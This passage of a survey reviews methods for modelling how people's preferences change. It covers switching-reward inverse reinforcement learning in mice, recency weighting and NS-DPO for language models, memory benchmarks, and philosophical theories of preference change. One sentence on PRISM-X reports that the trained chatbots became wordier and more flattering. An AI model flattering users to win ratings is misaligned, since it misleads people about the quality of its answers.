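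In a Markov chain, the chance of switching is the same after one burger as after forty in a row, so the chain can't capture causes that build up. In *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026) replace the chain with a small neural network that summarises the history so far. They tested it on a simulated agent that became 15 percentage points more likely to give up with each barrier it met, up to 90%. The network's estimate of the agent's goal after giving up was only modestly better than the Markov model's, with an average error of 5.6 against 6.1.

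### What the models found in mice

Much of the evidence comes from one experiment. Ten thirsty mice roamed a dark labyrinth for seven hours, with water at one of its dead ends, and ten mice that were not thirsty roamed it without a water port. Ashwood and colleagues selected about 200 similar runs from each group, each around 20 seconds long. For the thirsty mice, they recovered a "water" reward map and a "home" reward map. Water was worth more at first, and home overtook it after about six seconds. For the other mice, they recovered a home map and an "explore" map, in which many places away from the entrance were rewarding. In both groups, the model predicted held-back runs much better than methods with a fixed reward.

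The weights in this model depend on the number of seconds since a run began and are shared across all runs. The researchers therefore recovered the typical course of a visit, repeated hundreds of times, rather than a lasting change in any mouse. They also left out roughly the first 25 runs of each animal because they weren't studying learning.

Zhu and colleagues fitted regimes to the same kind of data and predicted the runs better. They found "thirsty" and "tired" intentions in the thirsty mice, and concluded that intentions change in steps rather than smoothly. The comparison doesn't establish this, because the models also differ in other ways. In their simulation, their method also did better when each model had only one reward function and so could not represent change, which suggests that some of its advantage comes from how it estimates rewards. The regime model also lets each run switch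 at its own moment, while the random-walk model imposes one time course on all of them. If mice turn for home abruptly but at different times, their average will still decline smoothly.

Ke, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency*, dropped the selection of similar runs and used 238 stretches of 500 steps. In their model, switches depend on where the mouse is, and rewards can depend on where it has just been. Recent locations matter because the port gave water at most once every 90 seconds, so a mouse that had just drunk had reason to leave. They found water, home and explore regimes, and their model predicted behaviour better than simpler switching models did.

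They also studied mice in an empty arena, using an earlier study's recordings of the animals' dopamine, a brain chemical linked to reward. The inferred rewards correlated with dopamine levels at 0.48 and 0.40 in two of the five regimes, and at between 0.04 and 0.27 in the other three. The comparison with dopamine is a useful check because it doesn't rely on behaviour alone, but the match is only partial.

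On the labyrinth data, Sheng and colleagues report a log-likelihood of −0.65 per decision for their network, compared with −0.73 for Ke and colleagues' model. Some of the gain may be artificial. At each step, the network's input includes the action the mouse has just taken, so it may already contain the choice the network is scored on. Sheng and colleagues' results also show how hard it is to count an animal's goals. The score improved from −0.87 with one intention to −0.65 with three and −0.52 with six. They chose three partly because the task has only two explicit goals, water and home, which leaves exploring as a third. They also judged that the gains levelled off from four onwards, and Ke and colleagues had used three as well.

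Wang, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling*, object to dividing behaviour into sharp regimes. A mouse can groom while it turns, so they describe movement as a mixture of 64 shared features whose weights follow a random walk. These features predicted human observers' behaviour labels better than a leading switching model did. But goals may still switch even if posture blends continuously. For the labyrinth, Wang and colleagues first divided the runs into water-seeking, home-seeking and exploring, and most of the features then belonged mainly to one of the three.

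In the labyrinth studies, the researchers tested their models on held-out runs or stretches from the same recordings. These tests show whether a model describes similar behaviour well, but not whether a model fitted to a mouse's first hours in the labyrinth could predict its behaviour in the last hours.

### Fits to people

Researchers have fitted related models to people in narrow settings. In *Toward Global Intent Inference for Human Motion by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Mehrdad, Sabbah and colleagues (2026) explained arm movements with seven possible costs whose weights change during a single reach. Letting the weights change reduced the average error by 27%, and one set worked across people and postures. These weights describe how the body carries out a movement, not what a person wants from life. *Modeling and Forecasting the Evolution of Preferences over Time* (2017) deals more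 directly with preferences. It links a traveller's preferences in one period to those in the next using a hidden Markov model, the same kind of switching structure as in the mouse studies.

*Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hausladen, Engel and Schubert, 2026) is the closest human counterpart to the mouse studies. It applies Zhu and colleagues' method to 50,390 decisions by 2,938 people playing public goods games, in which each player decides every round how much money to put into a shared pot. Contributions benefit the group but cost the contributor. The researchers first grouped players with similar contribution patterns, then fitted two intentions, one cooperative and one selfish. Some groups held one intention throughout, but 21.4% of players were "Switchers", who changed intention in 39–48% of rounds.

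Hausladen and colleagues interpret this as a distinct way of making decisions, not noise. But when the chance of switching is close to 50%, a player's intention in one round barely predicts their intention in the next, and a player who always chose at random between high and low contributions would look much the same. Switchers made up 41% of players in seven-round games, 34% in ten-round games, 10% in 20-round games and none in 30-round games. The researchers suggest that people experiment at first and settle down when they have time. If so, the switching reflects learning about the game more than a change in what the players value.

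## Giving recent evidence more weight

The models in the previous section all assume some pattern of change, such as a few switches or a random walk, and they forecast badly when the pattern is wrong. A modeller can avoid choosing a pattern by assuming only that recent choices reflect current preferences better than old ones do, and can then keep the fixed-agent model but give old data less weight or drop it. The hard part is deciding how quickly to discount old data.

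### How far back to look

Suppose that once a day an assistant offers a user a short answer and a long one, and estimates her chance of picking the long one from her last w choices. This method is called a sliding window. The estimate can be wrong for two reasons. If her true chance moves by b a day, the oldest choice in the window dates from a time when it differed by about bw, so old data adds an error of at most about bw. Each choice is also a noisy sign of her true chance. If one observation has a standard deviation of σ, the average of w observations has a standard deviation of σ/√w. Together:

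error ≤ about b·w + σ/√w

A longer window increases the first term and reduces the second. The total is smallest where its derivative is zero, which is where b = σ/(2·w^(3/2)). The best window is therefore

w = (σ / 2b)^(2/3)

If a person chooses each of two options about half the time, σ is about 0.5. If the chance of choosing one of them drifts by 0.2 percentage points a day, b is 0.002 and σ/2b is 125. The best window is 125^(2/3), or 25 days. The error is then 0.05 from drift plus 0.10 from noise, or 15 percentage points in total. If the drift is eight times slower, the best window is 100 days and the error halves to 7.5 percentage points.

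| Window | Error from old data (b = 0.002) | Error from noise | Total (b = 0.002) | Total with drift eight times slower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 days | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| 25 days | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| 100 days | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.075 |
| 400 days | 0.80 | 0.025 | 0.83 | 0.125 |

The formula overestimates the error from drift because it treats every choice in the window as if it were as old as the oldest. Under steady drift, the average choice is half that old, so with b = 0.002 the best window is closer to 40 days and the error is closer to 0.12.

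When preferences drift steadily, the error stops falling after a certain point. By day 1,000 the assistant has 40 times as many choices on record as on day 25, but all except the latest 25 are too old to help, and the error bound is still 0.15. If the user's preferences had stayed constant, 1,000 choices would have reduced the error to 0.016. Under drift, more data helps only if it arrives faster. With eight choices a day, the best window is about 12 days and the error halves, whereas without drift eight times as much data would cut the error to about a third.

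Tian, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *A Spectral Approach for the Dynamic Bradley-Terry Model*, proved a similar result for rankings that change over time. Their "bandwidth" h acts as the length of the window. The error from noise shrinks in proportion to 1/√h, and the error from drift grows in proportion to h², which is much smaller than h when the window is short. The drift error is this small partly because they estimate the ranking at a moment inside the record, where the errors from comparisons just before and just after tend to cancel. An assistant estimating today's preferences has no later data to provide this cancellation. The total error in Tian and colleagues' result can also shrink to zero, because they consider ever more comparisons within a fixed period, which corresponds to more choices per day rather than more days.

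The error starts growing again when learning stops. If a developer trains the assistant on data up to today and then doesn't update it for 100 days, a drift of 0.002 a day can add another 0.20 to the error.

### Fading out old data

A 25-day window gives full weight to a choice from 25 days ago and none to a choice from 26 days ago. Exponential discounting avoids this sharp cut-off by giving a k-day-old choice a weight of γᵏ. (Here γ discounts past data, not future rewards.) At γ = 0.95, the weight halves every 13.5 days. The resulting average is as noisy as one from a 39-day window, and the data in both has the same average age.

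After a sudden change in preferences, discounting gives the new data more than half the weight within 14 days, whereas the window takes 20. But after 39 days the window contains only new data, while choices from before the change still have 14% of the weight in the discounted average.

A constant step size gives the same discounting without storing any past choices. After each observation, the assistant moves its estimate a fixed fraction μ of the way towards the new observation:

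new estimate = old estimate + μ · (observation − old estimate)

If the step size μ is 0.05, each update multiplies the weight of everything learned earlier by 0.95. Many learning algorithms instead shrink the step over time. With steps of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, the estimate is the plain average of the whole record, so a new choice on day 1,000 can move it by at most 0.001.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) analyses constant steps in a harder problem, where an observer watches an agent that is still learning to maximise its reward and reconstructs the reward function from the agent's successive adjustments. The motivating example is an adversary's radar rather than a person. The true reward function jumps at random among a fixed set of functions, and the observer's algorithm has no information about when or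 how often it jumps.

What the observer learns depends on how often the reward function jumps relative to the step size. If jumps are rare, the observer in effect faces a constant reward function. If the jump rate matches the step size, the estimate responds to each jump. If jumps are much more frequent, the observer recovers only an average of the reward functions, weighted by how long each one applies. These results describe the limit of very small steps, so they do not give the size of the error for any particular step size.

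### Discounting old comparisons in language models

Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, applied exponential discounting to the training of language models. They start from the dynamic Bradley-Terry model, in which each score depends on the time t:

P(a over a′ at time t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a, t) − r(a′, t))))

According to Tian and colleagues, statisticians first applied this model to sports results in 1994, since teams get better and worse. On its own it has the same weakness as any time-indexed reward, because nothing connects the scores at one time with those at another. Son and colleagues get around this by estimating only the scores at the present time T. They use each old comparison as evidence about the present, with less weight the older it is:

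loss = −Σ γ^(T − tᵢ − 1) · ln P(aᵢ over aᵢ′ at time T)

Here aᵢ is the response the person preferred in comparison i, aᵢ′ is the one she rejected, and tᵢ is the date of the comparison. The newest comparisons, from time T − 1, have weight 1. As γ approaches 1, the weights become nearly equal and the loss approaches the ordinary one.

The method, Non-Stationary Direct Preference Optimization (NS-DPO), doesn't need a separate reward model. It extends Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a popular way to train a language model directly on comparisons. In DPO, a response's score depends on how much more probable training has made it:

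r(x, a) = τ · ln(π(a|x) / π_ref(a|x)) + a constant for each prompt

Here x is the prompt, π is the model in training, π_ref is the model before training, and τ sets the scale. The constant cancels in a comparison of two responses to the same prompt. NS-DPO puts these scores into the weighted loss, so each comparison makes the preferred response more probable relative to the rejected one, and older comparisons have less effect.

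To prove that the method works, Son and colleagues limit how far preferences can move in total, without restricting when or in which direction. This limit is the variation budget, B_T:

‖θ₂ − θ₁‖ + ‖θ₃ − θ₂‖ + … + ‖θ_T − θ_(T−1)‖ ≤ B_T

Each θ is the list of parameters of the best policy at one time, and ‖ ‖ measures the distance between two such lists. One jump of length 3 uses as much of the budget as 100 steps of 0.03. The budget also determines the discount used in the proof, γ = 1 − √(B_T / (d·T)), where d is the number of parameters. The method discounts old data faster when preferences may move further within a given period.

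Son and colleagues measure error as the reward the trained policy loses compared with the best policy at time T. Their upper bound on this error for NS-DPO shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/4), where n is the number of comparisons. The bounds for standard methods, which assume constant preferences, shrink in proportion to n^(−1/2). Halving the bound therefore takes 16 times as much data with NS-DPO, but four times as much with standard methods when preferences are constant.

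The bound shrinks with more data only if the budget, B_T, stays fixed or grows slowly. The proof assumes that data accumulates at a roughly constant rate, so collecting 16 times the data takes 16 times as long, and a fixed budget means that preferences move no further in total over that longer period. Under steady drift, the budget grows in proportion to time. The bound contains a factor of √B_T, so it would then increase with more data and guarantee nothing, which fits with the floor on a sliding window's error. The proof covers only policies whose scores are weighted sums of fixed features, and it assumes that the modeller knows B_T. In practice, a developer can try several discounts, check how well each would have predicted later choices from earlier ones, and keep the best. This works as long as preferences keep changing at about the same rate.

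### Experiments with simulated drift

Son and colleagues first tested the method on artificial data with eight parameters and 20 comparisons at each of 100 time steps. The true preferences changed steadily during the middle third of the time steps and stayed constant before and after. The parameters moved a total distance of about 3.1, so the formula gives γ ≈ 0.94. Final accuracy stayed above 80% for every γ from 0.5 to 0.97, so the exact value hardly mattered. Sliding windows that reached back no further than the last third ended up about as accurate but took longer to train. Longer windows were less accurate because they included outdated preferences.

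The main experiments used Llama-2-7b, a small language model from Meta. Accuracy here is the share of test comparisons in which the trained model scored the preferred response higher, so guessing would get 50%.

To simulate gradual change, the researchers shifted the labels on survey questions about global issues from American opinion to German, Japanese or Brazilian opinion, with a mixture of the two in between. NS-DPO predicted the final opinions with an accuracy above 60%, compared with about 55% for methods that ignored time. The researchers also tried writing the time step into each prompt and training with ordinary DPO, so that the language model could learn how opinions depended on the date, but this helped little. The test questions came from a later date than any in the training data, so the model would have had to extrapolate.

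To simulate sudden change, they labelled comparisons with one reward model up to a certain time and a different one afterwards, and varied how often the two disagreed. When the change came late and reversed most labels, NS-DPO was up to 20 percentage points more accurate than the standard methods, which weight all comparisons equally. After a change at step 81 of 100, only 20% of the data is new, so ordinary training mostly learns the old preferences. With NS-DPO at γ = 0.95, the new data has 64% of the total weight. At γ = 0.99 it would have only 29%, and the old preferences would probably still prevail.

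In another set of tests, the labels switched from favouring helpful responses to favouring safe ones. The researchers calculated γ for these tests from the date of the switch, which a developer would not normally know.

NS-DPO matched ordinary DPO when there was no drift, so Son and colleagues conclude that using it does no harm when a developer doesn't know whether preferences have changed. But at γ = 0.95, 100 equally sized batches reduce noise only about as much as 39 would if weighted equally. The test used 10,000 comparisons, which probably left enough data for this loss not to matter. An assistant that learns from one person's occasional choices has much less data to spare.

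When researchers simulate drift, they know the right answer, but they leave out much of what makes real change difficult. No individual changed her mind in these experiments. The change was complete before the test began, and the test came immediately after the last training data, so preferences had no time to change again. In the reward-model tests, the researchers assigned dates to the prompts at random, but real users often start asking about different things when their preferences change, and a developer has to separate new preferences from new topics.

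### Tests on people and on assistants with memory

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well old preference data remains useful. The researchers recruited 530 participants from 52 countries who had rated chatbot responses two years earlier. Each participant talked to four language models without knowing which was which. Two of the models had been trained on the old ratings, one on everyone's pooled ratings and the other with an additional component fitted to the participant's own.

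Participants preferred both the personalised and the pooled model to a generic model and to one that received a description of the participant in its prompt. Two-year-old data was therefore still useful, and a developer who discounted it heavily would have lost some of that benefit. But the personalised model was only slightly better than the pooled one, so most of the benefit came from preferences that participants shared. The result is weak evidence that each person's distinctive preferences had lasted. The trained models were also wordier and more flattering, and people tend to reward both traits in short tests, whatever their earlier ratings.

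Assistants with long-term memory have to decide which parts of a user's history still apply. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) points out that most metrics and modelling techniques for language models ignore changing preferences. Benchmarks have begun to include them. *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) tests memory for information that users later update, correct or withdraw, and *AlpsBench* (2026), which uses real conversations, found that current models have difficulty with preference drift.

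*HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) begins with a 13-week study of how 160 people's preferences changed. Participants named an event they expected in the next two weeks and rated six preferences that it might affect, then rated them again two weeks later. For 17.5% of the events that had happened or were under way, between two and five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. Some of this movement is probably noise. Ratings from people whose event didn't happen could have shown how much answers vary anyway, but the researchers left them out of this estimate. Most participants worked in data annotation or AI training, so they may not be typical users.

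Li and colleagues then generated six months of conversations for each of 360 simulated users, with life events that changed preferences at a similar rate. One user enjoys Socratic discussion until she becomes a chief executive, and then wants direct frameworks. She mentions the new job but doesn't state her new preference. In the test, a language model must pick the response she would now like best from five options, one of which suits her old preference.

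The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8% of questions correctly. Ten models scored below the 20% expected from guessing, partly because the researchers had removed questions that other models could answer without the history. When the models were wrong, they chose the outdated preference 29% of the time, compared with 25% if their errors had been spread evenly across the wrong answers. But they averaged 27.9% even on preferences that had not changed, and 25.1% on those that had, so much of the difficulty was unrelated to change.

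When Li and colleagues gave five of the models only the ten latest turns of conversation, all five became less accurate on changed preferences, and Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 52.1% to 42.8%. A typical conversation had about 27 turns, so a longer window might have worked better. Giving two newer models only the relevant conversations did not help either. On a sample of 200 questions, GPT-6 Astra scored 28.5% with the full history and 27% with only the relevant conversations, while Gemini 4 Argon scored 63.5% and 58%. Having both models first write notes on the user, including any changed preferences, lowered their scores further.

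Adding a single sentence in which the user stated her new preference raised the scores from 27% to 49% and from 58% to 69%. Weighting by date can emphasise the conversation about the new job, but the assistant still has to work out what the job implies for her preferences, and asking her would often be easier.

### When recent choices mislead

Recent choices are a poor guide when preferences follow a cycle. Suppose a user wants short answers from Monday to Friday and long ones at weekends. With γ = 0.95, the estimated chance that she wants a long answer stays fairly close to 2/7, or 29%, so the assistant always gives her a short one and is wrong two days a week. This is Krishnamurthy's case of a reward that switches too fast to track. Discounting faster doesn't help, because an assistant that copies yesterday's choice is also wrong twice a week, on Saturday and Monday. Copying the choice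 from seven days earlier would be right every time, but that requires assuming how her preferences change, which these methods were meant to avoid.

A window can follow slower cycles with some delay. With a 25-day window, the estimate lags about 12 days behind a preference that varies over the year. The assistant also has to relearn winter preferences every year, whereas a model with recurring regimes could retain them.

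Discounting by date can also let an impulse outweigh a considered judgment. Suppose a user spends an evening in January working out a budget and tells her assistant not to suggest expensive purchases. Sixty days later, tired and bored, she accepts one. At γ = 0.95 per day, her January instruction has a weight of 0.046, so the purchase counts nearly 22 times as much. The instruction may still be the better guide to what she wants, but the formula weights evidence only by its age.

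In the studies in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), people who had shared their emotions with an AI were more likely to choose an AI over a human for sharing emotions in future. The researchers caution that participants made this choice straight after the conversation, so it may have reflected a recency effect rather than a lasting change. A system that gave the latest choices the most weight would treat such an effect as the person's current preference.

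Keswani and colleagues suggest that reweighting like that used by Son and colleagues could be appropriate when people have changed their views for legitimate reasons, while noise-tolerant methods are better suited to random variation. The choice depends on why the answers changed, which Keswani and colleagues' kidney study did not establish. Developers have a similar problem when they update whole models. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of how language models can keep learning, treats the weight of new preference data as a decision about how far it should override earlier commitments, and discusses separately whether safety constraints should take priority over such updates. A developer could exempt some commitments from discounting, but would have to choose them by something other than their age.

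## Modelling the causes of preference change

An assistant that gives recent choices more weight can only adjust after Ana's preferences have changed. To anticipate a change, it would have to know what causes it. Suppose Ana, who now prefers burgers, develops gallstones. None of the 100 recorded lunches came after such an illness, so the assistant has no relevant choices to fit. But if it knew how gallstones affect what people want from food, it could predict her next order.

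A causal model makes preferences depend on the person's condition instead of the date. It has a reward function for each condition and a rule for how events move someone from one condition to another. The rule can apply to a person who has never been through an event, as long as the event affects her as it has affected others. Most theories of such rules come from philosophy and decision theory, and some of the best known take the first change in preference as given and cover only what else must change with it.

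### Motivating properties

Dietrich and List, who argued against explaining every change as learning, trace preferences to the properties of the options. At any time, only some of these properties motivate a person, and they call the set of motivating properties her motivational state, M. She also has a weighing relation, which ranks combinations of properties and never changes. Together they determine her preferences:

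x is at least as good as y in state M if and only if {properties in M that x has} ≥ {properties in M that y has}

One of their examples is a person who used to care whether food was rich but, after having gallstones, cares only whether it is healthy. Suppose Ana can choose among four dishes and now cares both whether they are healthy and whether they are rich.

| Dish | Properties | Ana's ranking now | Predicted ranking after gallstones |
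|---|---|---|---|
| Bean stew | Healthy and rich | 1st | Joint 1st |
| Burger | Rich | 2nd | Joint 3rd |
| Salad | Healthy | 3rd | Joint 1st |
| White toast | Neither | 4th | Joint 3rd |

We can infer the whole weighing relation from her current ranking: both properties together are best, then richness alone, then health alone, then neither. If gallstones leave health as the only motivating property, we can fill in the last column without new data. Burgers should fall below salad, to the level of toast. The same weighing relation fits her past. If only health motivated her until day 50, and richness began to matter on day 51, she would have switched from salads to burgers as she did, with occasional exceptions.

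Dietrich and List show that two assumptions lead to this structure. The first is that a person is indifferent between options with the same motivating properties. The second is that when a new property starts to motivate her, her preference between two options that both lack it stays the same. For example, if Ana starts to care about whether a dish contains fish, this should not change how she ranks a burger against a salad. They proved that these assumptions hold exactly when a single weighing relation generates her preferences in every motivational state. (The proof also requires that, whenever two motivational states are possible, so is the state made up of the properties they share.)

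To predict Ana's lunch after an illness, a modeller needs to know her weighing relation, which motivational states are possible, and which observable circumstances lead to which state. The theory does not supply the last of these, the causal claim, because Dietrich and List leave it to psychology to explain why a property starts or stops motivating someone. A modeller who specifies less gets weaker predictions. For example, if at most three properties can motivate Ana at once, a lunch can have 2³ = 8 combinations of them, so she cannot sort lunches into more than eight levels of preference. Evidence could refute this prediction, but the prediction would not help an assistant order her lunch.

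The theory is meant to describe people, but it can also prescribe if someone adds a standard for which properties a person ought to consider. In either use, the weighing relation stays fixed, which limits the changes the theory can explain. If Ana still cared about both properties but began to put health first, the theory could not explain the change. *A Model of Non-Informational Preference Change* (Dietrich and List, 2009) presents an earlier version, which treats options as points in a space where only some dimensions shape the person's preferences.

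### Generalised conditioning

A change in one preference usually affects others. If Ana comes to like burgers more, places that often serve burgers should become more attractive to her. Bradley (2007), in *The kinematics of belief and desire*, gives a rule called generalised conditioning for working out such effects. It extends the standard rule for updating beliefs so that it also covers desires.

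The rule uses "desirability", which measures how good it would be to learn that something is true. Let p and v be a person's probabilities and desirabilities before the change, and q and w those afterwards. The change begins with a set of possibilities A₁, A₂ and so on, exactly one of which is true. The new values for anything else, X, are then

q(X) = Σ p(X|Aᵢ) · q(Aᵢ)

w(X) = Σ [v(X and Aᵢ) + w(Aᵢ) − v(Aᵢ)] · q(Aᵢ|X)

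In words, the new probability of X is the average of its old probabilities under each possibility, weighted by how likely each possibility now is. The new desirability of X is an average over the ways X could come true, weighted by their new probabilities. The value averaged for each way is its old desirability plus the change in the corresponding possibility's desirability.

Suppose a colleague takes Ana to the canteen or to a café, with equal probability. Lunch is a burger 75% of the time at the canteen and 25% of the time at the café, and otherwise it is a salad. At first, a burger has a desirability of −1 for her and a salad 1, wherever she eats it. The canteen is then worth −0.5 and the café 0.5. If her tastes reverse, so that a burger is worth 1 and a salad −1, the rule gives

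w(canteen) = [−1 + 1 − (−1)] · 0.75 + [1 + (−1) − 1] · 0.25 = 0.5

The same calculation gives −0.5 for the café, so she now hopes for the canteen. The assistant can infer this even if it has not seen her choose between the two places after her tastes changed. The first equation describes how beliefs change. If Ana hears that there is an 80% chance of a burger today, the probability that they are going to the canteen rises from 50% to 0.75 · 0.8 + 0.25 · 0.2 = 65%.

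The rule is correct only if the person's preferences conditional on each possibility stay the same, which Bradley calls rigidity. For example, a dinner guest may prefer to bring white wine if the hosts are serving fish and red if they are serving meat. Phoning to ask about the menu should settle which wine to bring without changing what the guest prefers with fish. Bradley points out that rigidity can fail when someone learns about the effects of heavy drinking by getting drunk, or finds out that there is a snake in the house by stepping on it. Such experiences can change a person in ways beyond the information they provide. Unfortunately for modellers, they are also the experiences most likely to change preferences fundamentally.

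Generalised conditioning prescribes how to stay consistent. It takes the new probabilities and desirabilities of the possibilities Aᵢ as input, so it does not explain why burgers rose from −1 to 1 in the example. Bradley's 2007 paper considers only preference changes that begin with a change in belief, whereas *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change* also uses the rule for changes in desire. Grüne-Yanoff notes in *Preference change and conservatism* (2011) that any change in attitudes fits the rule for some choice of the possibilities Aᵢ. Like utility over whole histories, the rule therefore excludes nothing until the modeller specifies where the change began.

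Both equations assume that the person has a definite desirability for everything. Bradley represents an undecided person with a set of probability and desirability functions, which he calls avatars. Each avatar is one way she could make up her mind. If Ana can't decide between a flat near work and a larger one further out, one avatar might score them 10 and 5 and another 5 and 10. She prefers one flat only if all her avatars rank it higher, and making up her mind means losing the avatars that don't. The model doesn't explain why she loses one avatar and not the other. Grüne-Yanoff also identifies a kind of indecision that avatars cannot represent. Someone may prefer A to B and B to C without having compared A with C. But every avatar that ranks A above B and B above C also ranks A above C, so the model implies that she prefers A to C.

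### The smallest change

Generalised conditioning starts from a complete set of new desirabilities, but people often notice only that one comparison has changed. Grüne-Yanoff considers a diner who prefers an Afghan restaurant to a Bangladeshi one, and the Bangladeshi one to a Chinese one. After trying the Afghan and Chinese menus again, she finds that she prefers Chinese to Afghan. She can't just add this to her other preferences, because they would then form a circle. Leaving ties aside, three new rankings are possible:

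| New ranking, best first | Comparisons reversed |
|---|---|
| Bangladeshi, Chinese, Afghan | 2 |
| Chinese, Afghan, Bangladeshi | 2 |
| Chinese, Bangladeshi, Afghan | 3 |

Generalised conditioning does not favour any of them. The logician Sven Ove Hansson proposed choosing a ranking that accommodates the new preference while changing as little else as possible. This eliminates the third ranking but leaves the other two. A modeller can narrow the choice further by specifying which preferences should change only as a last resort.

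Hansson distinguishes four kinds of change. The diner's change is a revision, in which someone adopts a new preference. In a contraction, someone gives up a preference without replacing it. If the diner merely stopped preferring Afghan to Chinese, she would also have to stop preferring Afghan to Bangladeshi or Bangladeshi to Chinese, because those two preferences together imply the one she gave up. In an addition, a new restaurant opens and she has to rank it. In a subtraction, a restaurant closes. If the Bangladeshi one closes, she can still prefer Afghan to Chinese.

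Grüne-Yanoff defends small changes because revising preferences takes effort, unnecessary changes would disrupt long-term plans, and an old preference may be the result of reasoning the person has since forgotten. These are reasons why people should change little, but they do not show that people do. The rule also depends on how one measures the size of a change. If the favourite of four restaurants falls to last place, three comparisons reverse, but only one restaurant needs a new score. Smaller changes are therefore available in the example if one counts reversed comparisons, but not if one counts new scores. Grüne-Yanoff considers counting reversed comparisons more natural.

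Knowing why a preference changed can help a modeller choose between the rankings that the rule allows. Suppose the Afghan and Bangladeshi restaurants both have a Pakistani chef and so are very similar. If the diner has tired of that style of cooking, both should fall below the Chinese restaurant. Only one of the two rankings that the rule allows puts the Chinese restaurant first. Grüne-Yanoff accepts that the similarity would be a good reason to change the preference between the Bangladeshi and Chinese restaurants too, and that Hansson's model does not easily accommodate such reasons. A model based on motivating properties could explain why both restaurants fall, since the property they share no longer attracts the diner. But the modeller would need to know that the cooking was the reason for the change, and the rule takes only the changed preference as its input.

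### Surprise

Michael Cohen and Robert Axelrod (1984), in *Coping with Complexity*, do model the first change. In their theory, people change what they want when events surprise them. Their example is a factory manager who must divide a fixed number of working hours between production and maintenance. She believes assigning x units of labour to production will give an output of b̂·x − x², where b̂ is her estimate of how productive the labour is. True output is b·x − x² + c, where c is a negative number representing theft she doesn't know about.

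After each round, she works out which value of b̂ would explain the output. She may also value production work for its own sake, at w per unit, so she chooses x = (b̂ + w)/2. Her surprise, D, is actual output minus expected output, and it changes w:

new w = old w + [(x − previous x)/|x|] · (D/x)

So if she increases production and the result is better than she expected, she comes to like production more. The same happens if she cuts production and the result is worse than expected.

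Suppose b = 100 and c = −800, and she starts with x = 20 and w = 0. Output is 2,000 − 400 − 800 = 800, so she infers that b̂ = 60. She raises x to 30 and expects an output of 900. She gets 1,300, a surprise of 400, and w rises to 4.4. After a few more rounds, she settles at x = 43.9 with an output of about 1,663. A manager whose w stayed at 0 would settle at x = 40 with an output of 1,600. The best choice is x = 50, which yields 1,700. Both managers mistake the theft for low productivity and so assign too little labour to production, but the first manager's growing liking for production partly offsets the mistake.

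The model separates learning from a change in taste. The manager's estimate b̂ is a belief, while w is something she wants for its own sake. The model is both descriptive and prescriptive, because Cohen and Axelrod propose that surprise changes preferences and show that this can help someone with false beliefs. The manager with changing preferences produced more than one with fixed preferences for a wide range of starting values, but not all.

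The theory does not explain why surprise should affect w by this particular formula. Cohen and Axelrod chose it as an illustration that gives surprise a significant role without letting w grow out of control. To apply the model to Ana, an assistant would also need to know how good she expected each lunch to be, which her orders don't reveal.

### Cognitive states and simulated agents

A general framework for causal models comes from Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They extend the Markov decision process by adding the person's cognitive state, θ, which includes anything that affects how she evaluates an event, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The result, a Dynamic Reward MDP, has a reward function for each cognitive state and a transition function:

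R_θ(s, a, s′) and T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

Here s is the state of the world, a is the AI system's action, and s′ and θ′ are the states that follow. The function T gives the probability of each new cognitive state, so it contains the causal claims. (Because a can affect θ′, the system's own behaviour may be one of the causes, which raises problems that a later section takes up.)

For Ana, θ might have two values, one at which she picks salad 90% of the time and one at which she picks it 20% of the time. Suppose a diagnosis of gallstones has a 70% chance of moving her from the 20% value to the 90% value. The forecast after a diagnosis is then 0.7 · 90% + 0.3 · 20%, or a 69% chance of salad. The model is mainly useful once the assistant hears about the diagnosis, because before then it barely changes the forecast. If Ana has a 2% chance of being diagnosed by this time next year, and nothing else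 changes her, the forecast for that date is 21% instead of 20%.

Some recent work infers an agent's current priorities without modelling what changes them. In *Learning What Matters Now*, Cao, Quan and colleagues (2026) trained simulated agents whose priorities should change with circumstances. In one task, an agent queuing for food can wait its turn or push in before its energy runs out. In another, it crosses a maze in which deadlines shorten, hazards spread or energy becomes scarce. Their equation for how priorities change includes a term for causes such as urgency and risk, but the program does not model that term explicitly. A neural network estimates each objective's current weight from the last three time steps, and the agent acts on those weights.

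This agent reached the goal in 59% of maze runs, while one with fixed priorities did so in about 1%. In the queue, it succeeded 40% of the time, compared with 25% for the best alternative. Alternative agents that followed hand-written rules linking each type of event to a set of priorities almost never finished the maze. The researchers attribute this to the large number of ways in which events can combine. A causal model of a person would have the same problem, because a rule for how people react to an illness and another for how they react to a new job may not predict how someone reacts to both in the same month.

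The study treats priorities as more plausible the better the agent scores by them, and it discourages the agent from caring about objectives it cannot currently reach. As in the factory, changing priorities are useful because they improve results on a fixed measure. A person may keep caring about something she has no chance of getting, and a method trained this way would tend to miss that. The study does not test whether the method can recover what a person wants.

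### Do causes act alike across people?

Estimating T for a real person is difficult because most people go through a given event once, if at all. A modeller would have to estimate the 70% in Ana's example from other people who were in the same cognitive state before they had gallstones. In doing so, the modeller assumes that the cause was recorded and that it affects people in the same state alike.

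The second assumption is hard to apply because of how θ is defined. If θ includes everything that affects a person's evaluations, hardly any two people share a cognitive state, so there is almost nobody to pool. Broader categories leave more people to pool, but those people differ in ways that may matter. Even broad categories require a lot of data. With ten cognitive states and 20 kinds of event, there are 200 combinations, and each has nine independent probabilities to estimate, or 1,800 in total. The modeller also has to infer each person's state before and after the event from a limited number of noisy choices.

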